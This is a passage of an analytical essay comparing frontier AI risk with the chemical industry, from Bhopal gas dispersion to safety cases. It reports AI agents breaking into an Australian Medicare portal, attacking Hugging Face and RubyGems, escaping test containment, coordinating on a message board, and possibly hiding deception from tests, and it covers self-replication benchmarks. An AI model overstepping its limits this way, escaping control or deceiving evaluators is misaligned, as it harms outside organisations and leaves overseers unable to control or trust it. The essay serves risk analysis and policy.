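The spread depends on how stable the air is. Meteorologists grade stability from A, extremely unstable, to F, stable. In class F the air gets warmer by more than 1.5 °C for every 100 metres of height, according to lecture notes from IIT Kanpur (2022), so gas near the ground mixes upwards very slowly. For open country in class F, the American meteorologist Gary Briggs proposed these widths, with the distance *x* in metres:

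*σ*ᵧ = 0.04*x* / √(1 + 0.0001*x*)

*σ*_z = 0.016*x* / (1 + 0.0003*x*)

Briggs also gave larger widths for cities, where buildings stir the air. The table uses both sets, with a wind of 2 metres a second.

| Distance | Open country | City |
|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 195 ppm | 22 ppm |
| 5 km | 54 ppm | 6.5 ppm |
| 10 km | 25 ppm | 2.9 ppm |
| 20 km | 13 ppm | 1.3 ppm |

Between 2 and 20 kilometres the concentration falls about fifteenfold in either case. In open country the plume becomes 6.3 times as wide but only 2.3 times as deep, because the stable air holds it down.

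The choice of widths greatly affects the estimate of how far the danger extends. Emergency planners once treated an hour's exposure to MIC as potentially life-threatening above 5 ppm, but the same guideline is now 1.5 ppm. The open-country plume is still far above the new level at 20 kilometres, while the city plume drops below it between 10 and 20 kilometres. A stricter US guideline sets the level at 0.2 ppm, which both plumes exceed at 20 kilometres.

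The formula assumes that all the gas stays in the air. If the ground absorbed it at 1 centimetre a second, a plausible rate for a reactive gas, about 85% of the gas passing the 2-kilometre mark in open country would settle before reaching 20 kilometres. At 0.3 centimetres a second, about 44% would. The formula also assumes that the wind keeps its direction for the nearly three hours the gas would need to travel 20 kilometres.

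The estimate also leaves out the weight of the gas, which affects the result most near the source. The gas at Bhopal came out about 33 metres above the ground. With the open-country widths, a gas no heavier than air would hardly have reached the ground in the first few hundred metres.

### The cloud and the deaths

*Bhopal atmospheric dispersion revisited* (2012) accounts for that weight and for the droplets and solid particles that made the cloud even heavier. In its worst case, with a light wind, the plume rises to about 41 metres and then falls, and a concentration of 40 ppm reaches the ground about 410 metres downwind. Some places at ground level get around 1,000 ppm, at least ten times any earlier published estimate. This would explain why the gas did less harm around the plant itself than to people just beyond its fence.

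The paper treats 40 ppm as immediately dangerous to life or health. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health sets that level at 3 ppm, so the dangerous area would have extended well beyond the paper's 40 ppm line.

*Bhopal, Dunsmuir and TRPA1* summarises an earlier reconstruction, which estimates that exposure was above 25 ppm in the worst-hit areas, 8 to 19 ppm in "badly affected" areas, and below 1 ppm in mildly affected ones. Even these lower figures are consistent with many deaths, since 21 ppm for two hours killed half the rats in one experiment. Humid air offered little protection because MIC vapour reacts slowly with water vapour. It reacts quickly with liquid water, including the moisture on people's eyes and in their airways.

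*The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) reports that most of the immediate deaths occurred in the slum beside the plant. The French Ministry for Sustainable Development reports that the gas cloud extended more than 3 kilometres and covered between 20 and 50 square kilometres.

Two older models had mixed success in reproducing where people died. *Bhopal gas tragedy model simulation of the dispersion scenario* (1987), which included deposition and reaction with moisture, matched the sparse death records fairly well. In *Bhopal gas leak* (1995), Sharan, McNider and colleagues found that their simulated gas mixed too little to cover the area where people had died, and they recommended allowing for the extra mixing over cities. This loosely supports using the table's city column for Bhopal. *Epidemiologic Methods Lessons Learned from Environmental Public Health Disasters* calls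 the plume models "very imprecise" because there was too little local weather data. Researchers who studied survivors' lungs a decade later relied instead on how far people lived from the plant, how long they were exposed and whether they had run.

### Rivers across borders

A river dilutes a chemical much less than open air does, because its banks stop the chemical from spreading.

On 1 November 1986 a fire broke out in a warehouse near Basel owned by the Swiss company Sandoz. Water from the fire hoses washed pesticides, probably 10 to 30 tonnes of them, into the Rhine. They killed nearly all the eels for about 400 kilometres downstream, and the pollution flowed past France and through Germany into the Netherlands.

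On 13 November 2005, explosions at a petrochemical plant in Jilin, in north-east China, sent about 100 tonnes of benzene, nitrobenzene and related chemicals into the Songhua River. Harbin, a city of several million people, shut off its water supply for about four days while the pollution passed. The pollution then reached the Amur River and Russia.

In the open-country estimate, the gas has mixed with 14 times as much air at 20 kilometres as at 2. The Rhine carries about 1,000 cubic metres of water a second at Basel and a little over twice that where it enters the Netherlands, about 700 kilometres downstream, so the extra water only about halves the concentration of a pollutant. The pollution also spreads out along the river, which lowers its peak concentration, and some of the chemical settles or breaks down.

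The contents of the site still limited the total harm in both accidents. Distance protected people much less than it does against a gas, but those downstream had more time to act. The pollution took more than a week to reach Harbin, long enough for the city to close its water intakes, whereas the gas at Bhopal reached the plant's nearest neighbours within minutes.

### What remains at Bhopal

The gas had gone from Bhopal within hours, but the site is still contaminated 42 years later. Most of that contamination came from waste dumping rather than the leak from tank E610. NEERI and NGRI's *Assessment and remediation of hazardous waste contaminated areas* (2010), a study by two Indian government research institutes, records that UCIL dumped solid, liquid and tarry wastes on its own land from 1969 to 1984.

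The state government has now dealt with part of the waste left at Bhopal. On 1 January 2025, 12 containers carried 337 tonnes of it to an incinerator at Pithampur, an industrial town near Indore. Operators burned 30 tonnes in trials and the rest between 5 May and 30 June. Singh reports in the Hindi newspaper *Naidunia* that this left about 900 tonnes of ash. The ash weighs more than the waste did, probably because operators added lime and other materials during burning. Workers sealed it between plastic liners in a landfill, finishing on 8 January 2026. The operation cost 1.26 billion rupees, and officials still test the air and water nearby every 15 to 30 days.

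Later that January the state's chief minister, Mohan Yadav, visited the old factory without a mask. He called it a "now-cleaned campus" and announced a memorial there to the victims, Telegraph India reported.

Survivor groups reject that description. On 2 December 2026, the eve of the anniversary, four of them called the memorial a cover-up and demanded that the state sue Dow Chemical, which owns Union Carbide. In ETV Bharat's *Victims' Groups Dub Proposed Memorial As Bid To Bury Corporate Environmental Crime* (2026), one leader, Nawab Khan, said findings from eight official agencies showed at least 40 square kilometres poisoned with heavy metals and persistent organic pollutants. Another, Balkrishna Namdeo, said the roots of the trees planned for the memorial would reach 10 feet (3 metres) down, while the contamination lay at 300 feet (91 metres).

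An unnamed project official replied that the protesters had encroached on the land and had their own interests, and that trees had flourished at the site for years. Healthy trees are poor evidence about groundwater far below their roots, and the protesters' motives are irrelevant to what is in the water.

Burning 337 tonnes of collected waste could not clean soil or water that was already contaminated, so the incineration does not fully support Yadav's claim. The groups' figure of 40 square kilometres is harder to judge. *National Pollution Control Day* (Chaturvedi, 2026) reports that Rachna Dhingra, a campaigner for the survivors, gives the same area but also says nobody has tested the water adequately since 2018. If she is right about the testing, the present extent of the contamination is unknown. New well samples, taken by someone both sides accept, would help settle the dispute.

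Many residents now have piped water because of a court order. Dhingra says a recent investigation found sewage in the drinking water of more than 70% of the 42 affected neighbourhoods. The sewage comes from the city's drains, not from the factory.

### Why an AI failure need not stay local

Thirty tonnes of gas become less concentrated as they spread, because the total amount stays the same. Copying an AI model does not weaken it, though each copy needs hardware to run on. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A connection of one gigabit per second would transfer it in about 2 hours and 13 minutes, roughly as long as the gas took to escape at Bhopal.

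An AI agent can also do harm far away without copying itself, because it can send instructions over the internet to any computer that accepts them. Organisations that use agents have limited control over this. GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* describes a study, prepared for Australia's AI Safety Institute, of agents that deal with other organisations' agents. The study warns of risks that no single organisation can fully see or manage.

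Harm can also appear in many places at once if every user of a model is exposed to the same flaw. Suppose a million firms use the same model, and each has a 0.1% chance of a failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, about 1,000 firms have one each day, with little variation. If one flaw affects all the firms together, there are no failures on 999 days out of 1,000, on average, and a million on the remaining day. The average number of failures per day is the same, but in the second case repair crews, insurers and customers have to deal with a million at once.

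Ordinary software has already failed this way. In July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Hospitals, banks and airlines in many countries lost systems within hours of each other.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website while researching public spending on medicine. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a portal with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, between about 4 and 5 a.m. eastern Australian time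 on 19 June.

OpenAI later explained that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server through its public interface, without an account or password. The agent read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed its files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, deleted anything or kept its access. The defence minister, Richard Marles, said the portal held only aggregated figures (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

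Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Marles also said the agent's contact with three other sites, including the Institute's, seemed "entirely normal". The failed attempt in the later documents makes that description seem too generous, even if the agent obtained only public information there.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI waited until 10 September to tell Services Australia, the agency responsible, and then emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public. Staff there first looked at the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email, and the government announced it on 24 September.

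On 10 November the government said it would create an AI safety regulator with the power to impose penalties. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government had accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, including mandatory incident reporting and possible changes to criminal law. One option is an offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by a model. The government plans to introduce its AI legislation in 2027.

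Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* reported that OpenAI apologised in September for the breach and its slow response, but that it is not clear whether the breach broke any Australian law. The federal police have not opened a criminal investigation and said they had received no formal report of a crime.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor, and the evidence supports him. The breach shows that an American company's agent can get into a foreign government's server without anyone intending it to, but not that the agent could have got into a well-defended one. The portal was an old system, and the government has since asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected platform.

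### Self-replication

An agent that copied its own model to other machines and kept the copies running would be much harder to contain than the one in Australia, because its developer could not stop it by switching off the original. Nothing OpenAI has disclosed about the Medicare breach or the attack on Hugging Face describes a model doing this.

In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests some of the abilities an AI model would need to replicate itself, such as obtaining computing power, stealing a model's parameters and setting up lasting copies. The best model it tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and in nine of the 20 on the hardest versions. It struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would survive, and the institute concluded that models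 of that time posed no credible threat of self-replication.

That conclusion is 20 months old, and developers have released far more capable models since. Success on separate tasks is also weak evidence that a model can complete them all in a row. If replication took 20 steps and a model had a 90% chance of success at each, it would complete the sequence about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it would succeed 82% of the time. A modest improvement at each step could therefore turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds, so developers need to test the whole sequence and repeat the tests with each new model.

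### Repair at a distance

Defences can spread through the same networks as the harm. A developer that hosts its own model can change it for every user at once, or cut off an agent's access within minutes. A software company can send one patch to millions of computers. At Bhopal, nobody could recall the gas once it had escaped, or make it harmless from a distance. A chemical company can warn its other plants about a fault, but an engineer still has to visit each one to fix it.

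In October 2026, for example, the Australian government took several websites down and patched them urgently after researchers abroad used AI to find vulnerabilities in a popular programming language. In this case AI helped the defenders find the problem.

A failure can be repaired remotely only if someone notices it and tells the people affected. The residents of Bhopal knew about the gas as soon as their eyes burned, but Services Australia did not detect the breach of its portal. OpenAI could have sent a warning across the world in seconds, but it took 83 days. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a law requiring such reports, which are currently voluntary, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

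The repair also has to arrive before attackers use the flaw. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported that the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between a flaw's discovery and its use in an attack had shrunk from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. The report gives no source for either figure, so they are at best a rough guide. If half of the remaining vulnerable computers got a patch every ten days, 97% would still be exposed 10 hours after the discovery, and one in eight would be after 30 days.

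Some repairs cannot be done remotely. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update in under an hour and a half, but technicians had to fix many crashed computers by hand. A developer cannot revoke access to a stolen copy of a model, or to an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. It can publish a safer version, but people can keep using the old one.

Other harms remain after the AI system is fixed. A patch cannot make leaked medical records private again, or take back instructions for a weapon from people who have saved them. If an agent opened a valve at a chemical plant, its developer might cut off its access within minutes, but the gas would already be drifting towards people living nearby. Some damage can be undone, since an organisation with good backups can restore deleted files and banks can reverse some fraudulent payments.

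## Is the chemical industry a better comparison for AI than electricity or nuclear power?

The chemical industry is a poor guide to how far an AI failure could spread, because a copied AI model does not weaken with distance as a toxic gas does. It may still be a better guide than the usual comparisons to where the worst AI failures could begin. Narayanan and Kapoor, the best-known advocates of treating AI as an ordinary technology, compare its economic effects to those of electricity and its accidents to those of nuclear power.

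### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products each have their own speed limits. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but so lightly that it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes have serious consequences. A tool for predicting sepsis, made by the software company Epic, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. In their view, slow adoption gives institutions time to adapt.

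Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to catastrophic risk is resilience, which they define, quoting earlier work, as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". Governments would harden infrastructure, set up early-warning systems, require companies to report failures and help defenders use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose limiting who can have powerful AI because they think such limits are hard to enforce and leave society exposed if they fail.

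They discuss accidents separately from adoption, and rely on developers, market pressure and safety regulation to prevent most accidents. They admit this could go badly wrong, since one company's agent might control nearly every consumer device and destroy data everywhere, or an obscure company's agent might escape and copy itself. They class the second case as misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of its developer or user. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. They also expect adoption to weed out dangerous systems. If a robot sent to buy paper clips stole them instead, its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with something important.

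Their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute bases its argument about misuse on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, not on slow adoption. Someone who wants to use AI to make a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can obstruct each of these.

Narayanan and Kapoor have clarified their position twice since the original essay. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they restated their core claim that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. They said their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so a reader can accept one without the other. They wrote that keeping AI under control "doesn't even seem particularly hard", but conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI learns to improve itself.

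A year later, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) wrote more than 13,000 words about cases in which control had failed, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They present their view as a middle ground between those of cybersecurity experts and AI safety researchers.

### The argument against relying on slow adoption

The opposing argument has four steps:

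1. People use AI widely for ordinary purposes.
2. Some catastrophic harms need only one developer or site.
3. The size of those harms does not depend on how widely people have adopted AI.
4. Slow adoption therefore does not limit them.

The first step is hard to dispute. The figure for working hours shows that people use AI lightly, but a large share of the population uses it.

The second step has good evidence for small harms but little for catastrophic ones. In 2026 several developers' models broke into other organisations' systems during the developers' own tests. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* reported that security researchers had counted more than two dozen further sites, which OpenAI had not confirmed. OpenAI did confirm that its agents had attacked RubyGems, a store of code used across the software industry. Researchers said the agents had uploaded some 2,000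 malicious packages, while OpenAI called their actions "benign". None of this was a catastrophe, but it shows that a developer can harm outsiders with an unreleased model.

They also expose a gap in the idea that adoption weeds out dangerous systems. That works if a system has to be shown to be reliable before it gets access to anything important. OpenAI's agents were still being tested when they attacked Hugging Face, and nobody had given them access to its servers. OpenAI then paused some training and changed its safeguards, much as the robot's owners would. That partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but learning from mistakes this way is safe only while the mistakes are small.

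In *At a glance*, a list of their essays, Narayanan and Kapoor summarise a May 2025 essay in which they argue that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. The second step doesn't need such a threshold, since the Bhopal disaster was sudden even though UCIL had filled tank E610 batch by batch.

### Does the harm depend on adoption?

The third step is the most doubtful. An AI agent cannot do much damage without computers to break into, so a catastrophe may need many connected victims, which adoption creates. Two failures of ordinary software show when this objection holds.

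The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) compares the Hugging Face attack to the Morris worm of November 1988. Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a program meant to measure the size of the early internet, but a bug made it copy itself until machines stopped working. Within hours it had infected about 6,000 machines, around a tenth of the network. Their owners had not chosen to use the program and were exposed to it just by being connected.

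CrowdStrike's faulty update, by contrast, crashed only computers that ran the company's software. If a tenth as many customers had installed that software, about a tenth as many computers would have crashed.

A flaw in a popular AI model would resemble the CrowdStrike failure, and slow adoption of AI would limit the harm. An escaped agent that attacks outsiders would be more like the Morris worm. Its reach would depend on how many people had adopted the internet, which happened years ago, rather than on how many had adopted AI. Bhopal's victims were also outsiders, who had not bought the plant's insecticide but lived within reach of the gas.

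A simple formula combines the two cases. Let *a* be the share of people and firms that have adopted AI, from 0 to 1. The worst possible accident is then

*W*(*a*) = *W*₀ + *W*₁*a*

*W*₀ is the worst accident that could happen if the developer had no customers, and *W*₁ is the extra harm possible once everyone uses AI. Slow adoption reduces only the second term. If *W*₀ is a fifth of the eventual total, the worst possible accident at 10% adoption is already 28% as large as it would be at full adoption. If *W*₀ is a hundredth of the total, it is about 11% as large.

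For a toxic release, *W*₁ is close to zero, because extra customers do not make the gas cloud bigger. The comparison with chemicals therefore leaves out AI accidents that do more harm as use grows. Adoption can also change *W*₀. Defenders who use AI may fix the weaknesses that an escaped agent would exploit, but a hospital that has replaced its clerks with AI has fewer people to take over when its systems fail.

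The conclusion holds for any harm in *W*₀. Slow adoption of AI might still help by giving people time to build defences, but hospitals and power companies also tend to adopt defences slowly, and an attacker doesn't have to wait for them. Software patches, however, can spread much faster. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk, and they want governments to invest in protecting them.

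The argument is about hazard, not risk. Even if it is right, a catastrophe at a single developer could still be very unlikely.

### No AI disaster on Bhopal's scale

No AI accident has killed thousands of people, though the record is short and MIC had caused no such disaster before December 1984 either. But chemists already knew that MIC was poisonous, so they could have estimated what a leak from a full tank would do to a city. Experts disagree about whether AI poses a comparable hazard. The lack of a disaster is therefore slightly more informative about AI than it was about MIC, because it is evidence about whether the hazard exists as well as how often it causes harm.

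Narayanan and Kapoor compare the risk of catastrophic misalignment to that of an asteroid strike. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled whether it would. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that the risk from AI is more like that of nuclear war, which no measurement can settle in advance. This argument is more convincing for accidents like those of 2026, which depended on what staff noticed and decided. Research may still show whether particular models tend to deceive or escape.

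### Weighing a tank and testing a model

An inspector can work out how much MIC a tank holds, but has to use tests to infer what an AI model can do. An engineer who used to assess risks at ExxonMobil makes this comparison in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligent AI. AI developers have benchmarks, but not the years of failure data and detailed models of accident causes that safety engineers usually have.

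How much a test result shows depends on how often the test detects a real problem. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous capability, and the test never gives false alarms. A clean result lowers that chance to about 0.6% if the test detects the capability 95% of the time when it is present, but only to about 8% if the test detects it 20% of the time.

A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. The MIRI essay distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare that nobody notices until they need it. If a developer trains a model to pass tests for deception, the model may become more honest, or it may become better at hiding deception, which would turn an evident failure into a hidden one.

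Chemical hazards can also be hard to measure. The gauge on Bhopal's spare tank was badly wrong, and T2's owners knew what was in their reactor but not how violently it could react. Still, a regulator with a better gauge can measure how many tonnes of a chemical a plant holds, while there is no agreed unit for measuring what an AI model might do.

### Four technologies compared

| | Electricity in use | Chemicals | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
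|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | Practically every household and firm | Many thousands of hazardous sites | A few hundred reactors | A few leading developers, plus anyone running an open-weight model |
| Visibility of the hazard | Well understood | Quantities are measurable, but some reactions are poorly understood | Known sites and measurable radioactivity | Inferred from tests |
| Dependence on adoption | Total harm grows with use; the worst accident stays small | Harm to users grows with use; the worst release does not | More demand means more reactors, not larger accidents | Some severe accidents would need no customers; others would grow with use |
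| Reach | Usually one building | Usually a few kilometres, but much further by river | A region, sometimes several countries | Any connected system |
| Reversibility | Switching off stops the hazard at once | Nobody can recall a gas cloud | Contamination can last for decades | Developers can fix models they host, but not stolen or downloaded copies |
| Can an adversary act? | Yes, by attacking the grid | Yes, by sabotage or theft | Yes, by sabotage or theft | Yes, by misusing or stealing a model |
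| Can the system itself act? | No | No | No | Yes, an agent can look for ways around barriers |

AI differs from the other three most clearly in the last row. Suppose water could reach a tank by 50 routes, each with a 5% chance of being open. Water that enters one route at random has a 5% chance of getting through, but an agent that can try all 50 has a 92% chance of finding at least one open. Barriers that are good enough to stop leaks may therefore be far too weak to stop an agent.

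Narayanan and Kapoor instead used nuclear power to consider whether countries would race to deploy AI carelessly, and they noted that no such race had happened with nuclear power. A country that neglects safety suffers most of the accidents itself, so it has good reason to regulate. They excluded cyberattacks on foreign countries because they counted those as misuse. OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website was an accident that took the form of a foreign cyberattack, so it does not fit their division between accidents and misuse. If such accidents are common, some of the harm from a country's weak rules can fall on other countries.

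### The reference-class problem

An insurer assessing a 40-year-old woman who cycles to work could use the accident rate for 40-year-olds, women or cyclists. These rates differ, and no fact about her determines which one the insurer should use. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. It is worse for AI because people disagree even about which features matter.

The choice of which feature to compare largely determines what a comparison between AI and another technology or hazard will show. The time a technology takes to raise productivity points to electricity. The harm a single site can do points to chemicals or nuclear power, and the ability to self-replicate points to computer worms or infectious diseases.

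Choosing chemistry doesn't solve the problem. Changing Lanes' *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (2024), a newsletter essay, passes over nuclear fission as too obvious a comparison and takes three cases from industrial chemistry instead. It draws a different lesson from each:

- **Mustard gas:** Scientists reported its effects in 1913, armies used it in 1917, and countries agreed to outlaw chemical weapons in 1925. The lesson is to start negotiating limits on dangerous AI now.
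- **Dynamite:** It was useful for tunnelling and for killing people. The lesson is to make AI tools widely available, especially to defenders.
- **Leaded petrol:** General Motors ignored warnings about lead, which then harmed people for decades. The lesson is to listen to critics before a harmful product spreads.

The first two lessons conflict if the same AI model is useful for both attack and defence. The essay also says little about the danger Bhopal illustrates, because none of its three cases involves a tank leaking gas over a city.

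*AI is Not Normal Technology* doubts that AI belongs in the same class as electricity and suggests that it may need a new category, because earlier technologies assisted human thought while AI imitates it. It also points out that slow adoption is evidence about the institutions adopting a technology, not about the technology itself. Still, it is hard to say anything about the future of AI without some comparison, and even this paper compares the pace of AI adoption to that of social media, search engines and smartphones.

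Narayanan and Kapoor use past technologies to predict how AI will spread, but say there is "no useful reference class" for estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe. These positions are consistent, since many technologies have spread through economies and no AI catastrophe has happened. Without a reference class, the slow spread of electricity offers no reassurance about catastrophes. The MIRI essay compares industrial risks with the median estimate from a 2023 survey of AI experts, which was a 5 or 10% chance of human extinction depending on the wording of the question. By Narayanan and Kapoor's standard, that figure only summarizes personal judgements. They are right that it lacks a record of past cases, so it should carry less weight than a refinery's failure rate.

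It makes sense to choose a comparison that shares with AI the features that cause the outcome in question. Electricity is a good comparison for how soon AI will raise productivity, because that depends largely on how quickly organisations change. Chemicals and nuclear power are both better comparisons for whether a developer with few customers could cause a disaster, because that depends on what the developer has on site and how well it is contained.

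The chemical industry is a better comparison for AI than nuclear power because the people who use its products are also at risk. A farmer can breathe in pesticide and an office worker can act on an AI model's bad advice, whereas a household that buys nuclear power never handles uranium. Open-weight models also spread hazards among many operators, as chemicals do. Nuclear power is the closer comparison in one respect, because only a few companies can currently train the most capable models.

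Unlike the electricity comparison, the chemical comparison would have given people reason before July 2026 to worry about unreleased models. It would probably also have led them to expect, wrongly, that any harm would stay near the developer.

### Rules for sites as well as uses

If AI belongs to the mixed class, regulators need rules about how people use it and rules about what developers keep and do on their own premises. Chemical law has both kinds, with separate rules for using pesticides and for the plants that make them. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor think regulators are right to emphasise use over development, apart from some requirements such as transparency.

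In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, makes a similar case. She compares AI developers to chemical plants, biological laboratories and finance companies, where outsiders oversee internal operations as well as products. She argues that no existing policy on frontier AI would have required OpenAI or Hugging Face to tell even a government agency about the attack. She proposes regularly testing the best models inside each company, perhaps every quarter. In the longer run, government examiners could work inside AI companies, as they do in large banks.

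With quarterly tests, a model that entered internal use at a random time would wait more than six weeks on average for its first test, and up to three months. OpenAI's agents needed only a few days to carry out their main attack. It would be safer to test each model before staff start using it widely, and again whenever they give it new tools.

Developers' own policies already cover some internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, applies to released models and "in some cases" to internal models that might evade oversight. When it published the document in May, OpenAI (2026) said that a separate framework includes internal practices that go beyond legal requirements. Outsiders cannot rely on these practices as they can on legal requirements, because a company can usually change a voluntary policy when it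 likes.

The Foundation for American Innovation would rather build the capacity to respond to accidents than ban kinds of experiment. After the Morris worm, the United States announced a computer emergency response team within five weeks, but the wider network of such teams took until 2005 to mature. Chemical regulators require both prevention and response, since an upper-tier site needs a safety report and an emergency plan. AI companies and governments could likewise work to prevent breaches and prepare to respond to them.

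Rules for sites also fit Narayanan and Kapoor's principles better than one might expect. They call a government intervention "extraordinary" if it acts before anyone has shown harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A ban on releasing a model can meet the second criterion, because it burdens a developer for what criminals might do with its product. A duty to contain models during internal tests does not, because it falls on the company that creates the danger. If a legislature passes that duty after incidents like those of 2026, it does not meet the other two criteria either.

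### Safety cases

Major-hazard law also offers the safety case as a way to regulate sites that differ too much for one detailed rulebook. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. The operator makes a claim, supplies evidence and explains why the claim follows from it. A regulator can then look for weak points.

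British law made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people. An operator may not run an installation until the regulator has accepted its safety case. Operators of upper-tier chemical sites must write a safety report that serves much the same purpose, showing that they have taken all necessary measures to prevent major accidents. They must review it at least every five years and after significant changes. The authorities must stop a site from operating if its measures are seriously deficient.

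*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers use safety cases to explain why a model is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. It counts training and fine-tuning as development, so they could begin a safety case long before release. OpenAI took up the idea in a September 2026 paper, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

A safety case for OpenAI's July cyber test might have included these claims:

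| Claim | Evidence a reviewer could ask for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cannot reach the internet | An outside team's attempts to break out of the test environment | Agents got out through an internal service |
| Agents cannot contact each other | A check of every service the agents share | About 1,200 agents used a message board |
| Staff will stop the test if a barrier fails | A written rule for stopping, and a practice drill | Responders saw warning signs on 27 June, but the test continued |

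A reviewer who compared the first two rows might have noticed that both barriers depended on the same internal service. A safety case for a public chatbot would not have covered this test, because OpenAI had switched off several of the chatbot's safeguards.

Safety cases can fail too. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave later found that the aircraft's recently completed safety case was full of errors. The people who wrote it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. UCIL's managers could have written an equally reassuring document about Bhopal in 1984 by describing the refrigeration and the flare as designed. A safety case is useful only if someone independent checks it against the site, and checks again when the site changes.

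The operator also has to say how much risk is acceptable. According to the MIRI essay, well-run American oil and gas companies routinely accept, at most, very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of one death from a single source of risk. They demand much more protection where an accident could kill people in nearby towns. The essay's author knew of no major AI developer that had published an estimate of the risk remaining after its safeguards.

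Developers may be unable to reliably estimate the chance that a model causes a catastrophe. They can give better evidence about containment, because an inspector can check whether a test machine has a network connection without knowing what the model on it can do. If a model needs internet access to do its work, the developer would have to rely more on tests of its behaviour, and the safety case would be weaker.
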